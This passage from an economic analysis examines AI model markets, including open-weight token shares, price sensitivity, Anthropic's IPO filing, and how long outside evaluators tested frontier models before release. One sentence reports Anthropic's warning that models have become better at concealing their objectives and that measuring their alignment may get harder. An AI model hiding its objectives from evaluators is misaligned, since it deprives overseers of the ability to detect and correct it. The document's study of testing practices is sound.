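At equal capability scores, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones. Even so, closed models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter throughout 2025. The open-weight share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share consistently below 30%, which its own weekly figures contradict.)

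Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The capability score may not measure qualities that matter to customers, such as reliability on long tasks. Customers may also avoid open-weight models because they worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

In 2026, many of them stopped avoiding these models. By June, open-weight models generated 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that the venture investor Tunguz could classify. On Vercel's gateway, the change took only a few months:

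| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share of tokens had passed 70%.

In August, a token from a closed model cost on average almost eight times as much as one from an open-weight model, so closed models still accounted for 86% of spending. Anthropic alone received 65% of spending in July for 30% of the tokens. Price competition has been strongest for work that never earned the developers of closed models much money.

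Open-weight models gained share in a growing market. Total spending on the gateway rose 37% in July, so spending on everything except the four open-weight developers that Vercel counts rose by about 30%. A developer's income can therefore rise even as its share of tokens falls.

Z.ai's GLM 5.2, released in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, may be more of a threat. Both are designed for agents working on long tasks, and GLM 5.2 sells for about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8. Together the two models attracted substantial use at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, and they accounted for nearly all of the increase in open-weight spending that month. Customers evidently pay more for a better open-weight model too, so part of the premium for closed models comes from capability and could disappear as open-weight models improve.

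### How long a lead lasts

Models now stay at the top for less time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each held the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index for about a year. Since April 2024, the top position has changed more often, usually with a smaller improvement each time. In 2025, the most popular model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months.

Customers have moved to new models just as quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went through models that had not been available there six months earlier. Much of this shift comes from AI companies replacing their own models, so the figures overstate how often customers change supplier.

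A closed model's lead over the best free alternative may matter more for its price. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, averaged across benchmarks. But a model can match an older rival's scores and still be worse at a particular customer's work. Claude's long dominance in programming suggests that some leads last much longer than the benchmarks imply.

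Followers can catch up faster through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Followers can collect the answers through the same API that brings in the leader's income, so an early release lets them start copying sooner.

American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It isn't clear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation.

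If Chinese companies have caught up mainly through distillation, a developer could keep its lead for longer by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect its model's answers. Blocking those accounts would gain the developer little time if the companies have mostly caught up through their own research.

### How customers respond to price

A customer who barely reacts to price gives a developer more freedom to charge for a lead. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The two OpenRouter studies report very different values:

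- Demirer and colleagues estimate 1.11, so a price cut of 10% raises use by about 12%.
- Aubakirova and colleagues estimate 0.05 to 0.07, so the same cut raises use by less than 1%.

The two studies measured different things. Aubakirova and colleagues compared all models with one another. Expensive models are usually better, and their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise put off, so customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their estimate of price sensitivity is 0.55 when they ignore which model a host is selling and 1.08 when they take it into account.

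Their preferred figure of 1.11 avoids this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so it measures how customers choose between hosts, not whether they would leave Claude for Gemini. OpenRouter's software also makes many of these choices automatically. Its default rule favours cheaper hosts, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. Under this rule, a host with a tenth of a model's traffic would gain about 1.8% more tokens from a 1% price cut even if no customer noticed, so the rule could account for the whole effect.

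Neither study can show how many customers a developer would lose if it kept its price as its lead shrank. Measuring that would require closed models whose prices change while their quality stays the same, but developers rarely change those prices.

### How loyal customers are

Aubakirova and colleagues tracked each model's users by the month they started. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later. Users who started later left faster. The researchers conclude that customers stay with the first model that solves a problem no earlier model could, because they build their software around it.

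If they are right, switching costs give developers a reason to release first. However, the earliest users may have been more loyal to begin with. Many people who tried Claude 4 Sonnet in its first month had probably been using Claude 3.7. Even in these unusually loyal groups, about 60% were no longer active after five months.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives some idea of what happens when a model is briefly unavailable. Anthropic released the model on June 9, and within four days it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic then suspended access to comply with a US export-control directive and restored it on July 1.

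Daily use returned almost to its earlier level. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway was 65% in May, 61% in June and 65% again in July. Three weeks without its newest model therefore cost Anthropic some sales but didn't visibly damage its position, perhaps because many customers used Opus 4.8 instead. But nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 in July hadn't used it before the suspension, so most of the new demand came from different customers. This is only one case, and the model had been on sale for just a few days before the suspension.

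Vercel seems to disagree with Demirer and colleagues about how many models customers use. On Azure, just over half of firms used a single model in mid-2025, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several still sent over 90% of their tokens to one, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that they were mainly trying out the others. Vercel reports that its largest customers, those making at least 10 million requests a month, regularly use an average of 35 models.

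These findings conflict less than they appear to. Vercel counts a model as regularly used if it receives 100 requests a month, which is 0.001% of 10 million requests. A customer could use 34 models at that level and still send nearly all its requests to one other model. Vercel's customers also have many more models to choose from than Azure's had, and a large application may use small models for minor steps such as sorting requests.

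Large customers seem able to shift their work quickly. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five moved at least a quarter of their tokens to different models. The theory of switching costs predicts this for customers with the most to gain. But Vercel doesn't give the same figure for small customers, so its data can't show whether large ones move sooner.

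### What buyers say in surveys

Surveys can reach companies that buy directly from developers, which the gateways' records don't cover. Venture capital firms run the most widely quoted surveys, and they have stakes in the companies they rank. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, a16z has invested in OpenAI, and both have invested in OpenRouter.

Each firm's survey puts the company it has invested in first:

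| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Enterprise use | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Enterprise spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| a16z, expected for 2026 | Enterprise spending | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Spending on its gateway | 61% | 12% | 21% |

The mid-2025 figures come from National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), and the blogger kcalhoon quotes the December ones. The a16z forecast, reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, comes from 100 chief information officers at very large companies, who put OpenAI's current share at 56%.

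The difference could also have causes other than bias. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for Menlo, some of them at startups. Startups write a lot of software with AI, and Anthropic is strongest in programming. Large companies may have signed contracts with OpenAI when it had few rivals. Vercel's customers build web applications, which probably explains why Anthropic's share is even higher among them. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole market.

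The surveys agree that Anthropic gained customers quickly in 2025. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 44% of large companies were using its models in production, and that Anthropic had gained more since May than any other leading developer. The usage records also show strong demand for Claude, especially in programming.

Surveys and records differ more on how often customers switch. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while shares on OpenRouter could change completely within a few months. This is partly because OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch easily, and partly because a company can add a supplier without dropping the old one. a16z quotes Yipit data on about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have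 used both. A company that moved most of its work from one to the other while keeping both would not count as having changed provider, but the old supplier would lose most of that company's spending.

The low rate of switching between suppliers also fits the evidence that new Claude models mostly replace old ones. Many companies get a better model by upgrading with their current supplier. That gives a developer some time before its customers leave, if its next model is good enough.

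### Whether safety affects the choice

Menlo's 2024 survey asked companies why they had moved to a new model. Willison (2024) quotes the results: 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. If these answers are taken literally, security and safety mattered to buyers at least as much as capability did.

The answer is hard to interpret because "security and safety" can mean many things. A bank may want a supplier that keeps its data private, and a retailer may want a chatbot that doesn't insult customers. Neither necessarily cares how long the developer spent testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies may also say safety matters because it sounds responsible. In the same report, Menlo attributed Anthropic's gains that year to some companies moving to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the most capable model.

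The usage records can't show whether customers reward safety testing, because none of the studies compared how customers respond to safer and less safe models. Demirer and colleagues' analysis of demand included price, speed and the length of text a model can handle, but no measure of safety. The popularity of open-weight models for role-play suggests that some customers even prefer fewer safeguards, if Aubakirova and colleagues are right about the reason. To find out whether customers reward testing, a study would have to track what they do after a developer publishes unusually good or bad safety test results for a model whose price and capability stay the same.

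## What company filings and accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes information on both its customers and its costs, while usage records and surveys cover only some of a developer's customers and none of its costs. A company must file this form with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter results.

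Investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in a registration statement, so the figures in it deserve more trust than a survey run by an investor, though the third-quarter figures are unaudited. The warnings about risk are weaker evidence, because a company protects itself by listing everything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list of risks fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

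### Who pays Anthropic, and for what

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The quarterly figures below come mainly from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Those for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

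| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | – |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about 49% | – |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | −$0.57 billion |

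Operating profit leaves out the much larger net losses that made headlines. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. That charge has no bearing on whether selling access to models is profitable.

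Anthropic earned about $13.1 billion, or 80% of its revenue, in the first half of 2026 from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). This figure approximates API income, although it may include use of Anthropic's own tools billed the same way. Nearly half of the company's revenue in that period came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, rent it computers and compete with it.

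*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to roughly $8.3 billion. In 2025, two unnamed customers provided 12% each. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats a guess by some investors that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools. Both tools already offer models from Anthropic's rivals, so if the guess is right, these two customers could shift work away from Claude without changing their own products.

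Most of this revenue isn't under long-term contract, so customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. By June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, meaning sales under contract that it had yet to deliver. That is less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. It has been offering lower token prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a non-cancellable minimum spend.

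So far, customers have used their freedom mainly to buy more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had left. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months. Half of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) pay Anthropic $100,000 a year each, but their spending on Anthropic was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Spending that small gives these companies little reason to look for a cheaper supplier, but it also means that few of them depend on Claude yet.

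Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from use that broke its rules. Fried writes that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation. If they are right, companies paid Anthropic a substantial sum while training their own models on Claude's outputs, which shortened Anthropic's lead.

### What it costs to stay ahead

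Anthropic spends little on serving customers compared with what it charges them. Kahn puts the cost at $2.4 billion in the first half, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of Anthropic's computing spending goes to other uses, chiefly research on future models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports $8.95 billion for all computing and infrastructure in the same period, about $6.5 billion more than the cost of serving customers.

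Kahn describes $9.7 billion as the computing and infrastructure costs of research, but that description can't be right if Franzen's total is correct. The two figures would be consistent if the $9.7 billion also included researchers' pay, because Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff.

High margins make lost sales expensive. When a customer takes $1 million of work to a rival, Anthropic saves about $150,000 in serving costs, which leaves it about $850,000 worse off. The loss is somewhat smaller if the customer was buying through a cloud marketplace, because Anthropic no longer pays the marketplace's fee. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half.

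*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half and 58%, or $9.86 billion, in the third quarter. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went on computers rented at short notice, at prices well above those in Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Matching employees' donations to charity added another $2.0 billion of expenses. Without the donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so its return to a loss doesn't mean that selling Claude had become unprofitable. The extra cost of computing did reduce its margin, however. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating margin, excluding donations and pay in shares, of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

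### How a training run pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the economics of training in an August 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 million to train a model in 2023. In 2024 that model brings in $200 million, and the company spends $1 billion training a better one. In 2025 the second model brings in $2 billion, and the company spends $10 billion on a third.

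| Year | Revenue from the existing model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, although each finished model has earned twice what it cost to train. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate business. In those terms, the 2023 model made $100 million and the 2024 model made $1 billion, and the company is losing money only because it keeps training more expensive models. If it stopped training, it would be profitable until its last model became obsolete.

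Amodei assumed that the cost of serving customers would not change this conclusion. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the model that earns $2 billion has $1.7 billion left to cover its $1 billion training cost. If serving took half of revenue, the model would only break even.

The example also gives each model a full year of sales. Spread evenly, $1.7 billion is about $142 million a month, so the model needs just over seven months to pay for its training. Suppose that its margin disappears once a rival offers something as good, and that the company spends one extra month on testing while the rival's date stays the same:

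| Rival catches up after | Profit without the extra month | Profit with it | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $700 million | $558 million | 20% |
| 9 months | $275 million | $133 million | 52% |
| 7 months | −$8 million | −$150 million | no profit to lose |

The extra month costs $142 million in each case, but a developer with a seven-month lead wouldn't train the model at all if it expected this outcome. The example exaggerates the loss for a company like Anthropic, which keeps earning money from its older models during a delay.

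Anthropic's own results followed Amodei's pattern in 2025 and then departed from it. Its operating loss that year exceeded $8 billion, by 程's account. In the first nine months of 2026 the loss was $1.26 billion, because revenue had grown 13-fold from a year earlier while computing costs had grown a little over fourfold. Revenue in the first half of 2026 alone exceeded Anthropic's operating expenses for all of 2025. This fits the idea that training a model in one year brings in revenue the next year, but company totals can't show that any one model covered its cost, because Anthropic builds several models on the same research and some of a new model's customers would have kept using the old one if the new one hadn't been released.

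### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

If customers pay for a capability lead, a developer that loses its lead should grow more slowly soon afterward. Anthropic's third quarter looks like a test of this. Its revenue grew by 47%, or $5.4 billion, after growing by 144%, or $6.8 billion, in the second quarter.

Zvi Mowshowitz connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI and others. That last point matters because a market-wide cause should have slowed the others too.

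Vercel's records give this explanation little support. Anthropic's share of spending was as high in July as in May, and customers spent more on Opus 4.8 than on any other model. The records cover only one gateway and the first month of the quarter, so customers may have left later or through other channels.

Mowshowitz also mentions data-retention problems with Claude Fable, which Anthropic discusses in the filing. A bank or hospital may be unable to use a model if the supplier keeps its data, however capable the model is. Anthropic would then lose sales because of its terms, not because a rival had caught up.

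Mowshowitz also raises the possibility of a seasonal dip, since businesses may use less AI during the summer. Anthropic's results from the previous summer show no sign of one. It earned $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than in the first half of that year. But growth this fast could hide a dip, and one summer is too little to establish a pattern.

A shortage of computers could also have held back sales. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply. The $5.0 billion of short-notice computing suggests that demand exceeded Anthropic's plans, and *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. If Anthropic had been losing customers, it would have had less reason to pay extra for chips, unless it wanted them for research.

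Price cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic says that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises growth from 47% to 52%. The real effect may be smaller, because lower prices probably encouraged some customers to use more.

Customers had also started to watch their spending. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described an AI consultant's client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". This fits the fall in the average price per token on Vercel's gateway in July and August. Rogers's point is also a form of the argument about capability leads,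 since customers economise most easily when a cheaper model is good enough.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 doesn't help explain the slowdown. It lasted from mid-June until July 1, so nearly all the lost sales were in the second quarter. The suspension lowered that quarter's revenue, which should have made third-quarter growth look faster.

The slowdown may also need less explanation than the earlier surge. Revenue grew about 49% in the last quarter of 2025, almost the same rate as in the third quarter of 2026. Growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue by 35 in a year, which no company of this size could sustain. Anthropic warned investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

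One quarter's results aren't enough to identify the cause, because all these influences were present at once and most would have had the same effect. Monthly revenue for each model would help. If weak models were responsible, growth should have fallen most among customers who regularly compare suppliers, and those customers should have spent more with rivals. If a shortage of computers was responsible, sales should have jumped whenever new capacity arrived. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but a recovery would be just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic has since released a stronger version of Fable at a lower price.

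### Paying for computers years ahead

Spending commitments also put pressure on a developer's income. Anthropic has agreed to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. 吕 reports that about $69.8 billion of this is due in the 12 months to September 2027. Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, which would not cover those payments, even before staff and other costs.

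In the filing, Anthropic writes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Otherwise it won't generate enough cash to meet the commitments. Some contracts require minimum payments however much capacity Anthropic uses. A draft of the prospectus included the line "We must pay Google the difference," which Dina (2026) used as a title. Anthropic also warns that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements.

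Deutscher reports that Anthropic usually reserves computers 12 to 18 months before it needs them, so it has to estimate demand for models that don't exist yet. If it reserves too little, it has to turn customers away or rent more at high prices, as it did in the third quarter. If it reserves too much, or if a new model sells badly, it still owes the same amount.

If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 10% ($1.7 billion) lower and its computing costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have grown from $0.57 billion to about $2.3 billion. If computing costs had also fallen by 10%, saving almost $1 billion, the loss would have been about $1.3 billion.

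It is less clear that fixed commitments give Anthropic a reason to release any particular model sooner. Anthropic must pay these bills whether or not it releases the model, so, like the cost of a finished training run, they don't change what it loses by waiting another week. Idle chips do add to that loss, because a company that has already paid for them can serve extra customers at almost no further cost. But it can also use the chips to train its next model or run more safety tests.

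The commitments could affect release dates more if missing a sales target threatened the company's survival. Anthropic is far from that point. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at the coming year's rate even without revenue.

The $895.4 billion total also overstates how firmly Anthropic is bound. About $213.8 billion of it is subject to conditions or termination rights that apply before the agreements take effect. Either side can cancel the SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. Only about half of the total falls due before the end of 2030. The commitments therefore give Anthropic a reason to keep growing over several years, which makes frequent releases more valuable, but they are weaker evidence of pressure to shorten a particular safety test by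 a week or two.

### Developers with other income

If API sales drive fast releases, developers that depend on them less should release more slowly. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and calls this the inverse of OpenAI's mix, which is mostly consumer revenue. Google depends on API sales least of the three. In 2024, advertising brought in about $265 billion of its parent company Alphabet's $350 billion in revenue.

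The main general-purpose and reasoning models that the three companies released in 2025 don't follow this order neatly:

| Developer | Main source of income | Main releases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses paying by use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) |
| OpenAI | Consumers | GPT-4.5 (February), GPT-4.1 and o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) |
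| Google | Advertising | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |

OpenAI released models at least as often as Anthropic. Google released fewer new generations, as the argument predicts, but it also updated Gemini 2.5 Pro between the two releases in the table, and version numbers are a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of their income from differences in staff, chips and research strategy.

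Companies that also earn money from subscriptions or advertising are still under pressure to have a good model. People who pay a monthly fee for ChatGPT can cancel it, and Google uses Gemini in the search engine that carries its advertising. Subscribers may be slower to leave than API customers, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also has more to lose if they leave.

OpenAI has to satisfy investors as well. According to 吕, OpenAI reportedly cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A developer that needs new investment every year or two may hurry to release a strong model before asking for money, whatever its customers are doing. Google can pay for its models from profits, so it can wait more easily. It also gains when Claude sells well, because it is an investor in Anthropic and a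 supplier to which Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that commercial goals and competitive pressure play a part in its safety decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). This is unusually direct support for the claim that competition affects safety work, because it comes from a developer with a legal reason to be accurate. But it is a general statement in a list of risks, and it doesn't identify a test that Anthropic shortened or a release that it brought forward.

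Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. On this reading, Anthropic sees its situation much as the racing theories describe it, where slowing down makes sense only if competitors do the same.

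The amendment added a warning that this kind of acceleration may be close. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up progress enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic hasn't yet determined that any existing model meets this threshold and is still assessing the data, but it writes that it "may imminently" reach that point. If development became twice as fast but safety tests took just as long, they would take up twice as large a share of the time between models.

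Deutscher reports that Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain research tasks that its models now do automatically. This would reduce the speed that Anthropic says it needs to keep up with its rivals. Careful work can also be slow because models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

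Restrictions on how customers use a model can directly reduce sales. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or buy nothing. Its revenue still more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, so any loss was small compared with the growth in demand. The dispute is also about how customers use a model after release, and a developer could keep such restrictions while spending less time on tests.

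Anthropic also gives investors commercial reasons for caution. A harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulation, damage its reputation and drive customers away, and the losses could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. A company whose customers can leave without notice has more to fear from such an event than one with long contracts. Customers' freedom to leave therefore makes a faulty release expensive, as well as a late one, at least when they can see the fault and blame the developer for it.

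Franzen reports that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. The company has accepted this legal risk to have its models tested, but a developer with less money might not.

Shareholders will have limited power to object if Anthropic delays a model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will act as a safety body and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The people who signed the computing contracts would therefore largely decide whether to delay a model.

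## How long models were tested before release

If competition shortens testing, outside evaluators are likely to get little time with new models, or less than they used to. In its filing, Anthropic identified no test that it had cut short, but developers and evaluators often publish how long a group had access to a model before its release.

Complaints about rushed testing tend to combine three claims: the testing window was short, competition made it short, and testers missed something as a result. The dates when testers had access to the model can establish only the first claim. The second requires evidence of how the company chose its release date. The third requires evidence of a fault that was found later and that a longer test would probably have caught.

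### Reported testing windows

Most of the dates below come from system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with their models. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and checked only some of the results but quotes the original wording for most entries. The figures for GPT-4 and the "days" for o3 come from an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, which The Decoder summarises in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) covers GPT-5.2, and the last entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

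AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

| Model and release | Reported window | Tester | Who reports it | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | OpenAI and outside experts | *Financial Times*, via The Decoder | Consistent: OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022 |
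| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week, or about 2.5 months | OpenAI; outside red-teamers | 2024 press reports; miclchen | OpenAI's dates imply the longer period |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days | METR | miclchen | No known dispute |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR | METR | OpenAI gives the same figure |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About a week | METR | miclchen | No known dispute |
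| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | – | Google published documentation after release |
| o3, April 2025 | "Days", 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI staff; METR and others | *Financial Times*, via The Decoder; miclchen | OpenAI gives 15 days and defends its process |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks' access, three weeks' testing | METR | METR; miclchen | No known dispute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | A week or less | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
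| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | METR | miclchen | No known dispute |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days; one week | UK AISI; CAISI | miclchen | Anthropic's own figures |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Several weeks for customers; unknown for safety testers | Business customers | Kahn | OpenAI denies that its "code red" set the date |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days; one week | UK AISI; CAISI | miclchen | Anthropic's own figures |
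| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | SecureBio | miclchen | OpenAI's own figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3 days | Apollo Research | OpenAI | OpenAI's own figure |

These cases aren't enough to calculate an industry average, because many models had outside tests whose length nobody published. A model's absence from the table doesn't mean its developer kept the testing time secret.

Comparing how long the same tester had with each model gives a fairer picture of the trend. METR had six days with o1-preview, a week with GPT-4.5, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its testing periods grew during 2025, then shrank a little. AISI had about a week with each of two Claude models in late 2025, then three working days with Opus 4.6. Short testing periods were already common by September 2024, and the records since then show no steady decline.

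Most of these testing periods are far shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving access on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the August 7 release, although METR's evaluation took only three weeks.

### From six months to "days"

The *Financial Times* article on o3 contains the most detailed allegation that OpenAI reduced its testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate models, with fewer resources than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called this "reckless". The *Financial Times*'s sources also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

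Comparing the "days" of testing for o3 with six months for GPT-4 probably exaggerates how much testing time shrank. OpenAI started recruiting experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, and they tested several versions while the model was still in development. The figure for o3 seems to cover only the time a tester had with a nearly finished model. Measured the same way, some of GPT-4's testers might also have had much less than six months.

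OpenAI's figure of 15 days and METR's of three weeks may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. Both figures are also compatible with the newspaper's account. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on testing with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK institutes. Some of these outside organisations, or OpenAI's own staff, could have had a few days while METR had three weeks. METR still thought its time was short. *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with o1, whose preview version appears in the table.

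OpenAI also appears to have left out a useful test. Its earlier plans included fine-tuning models, or training them further on specialised data, to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. This requires custom data and outside experts, and the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Without such training, a model can seem less dangerous than a determined attacker could make it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biological, cyber or self-improvement risks. The missing test makes that conclusion less certain but doesn't show it was wrong.

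The two figures for GPT-4o may also refer to different work. According to press reports in 2024, OpenAI had about a week for its main safety tests. According to the GPT-4o system card, outside red-teamers used various versions of the model from early March, about two and a half months before release, until late June, more than a month after release. A company can let outsiders test early versions for months and still have only a week to test the final version itself.

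Critics faulted Google for publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documentation after customers had started using the model, because outsiders couldn't check the tests beforehand. Google may still have carried out the tests properly.

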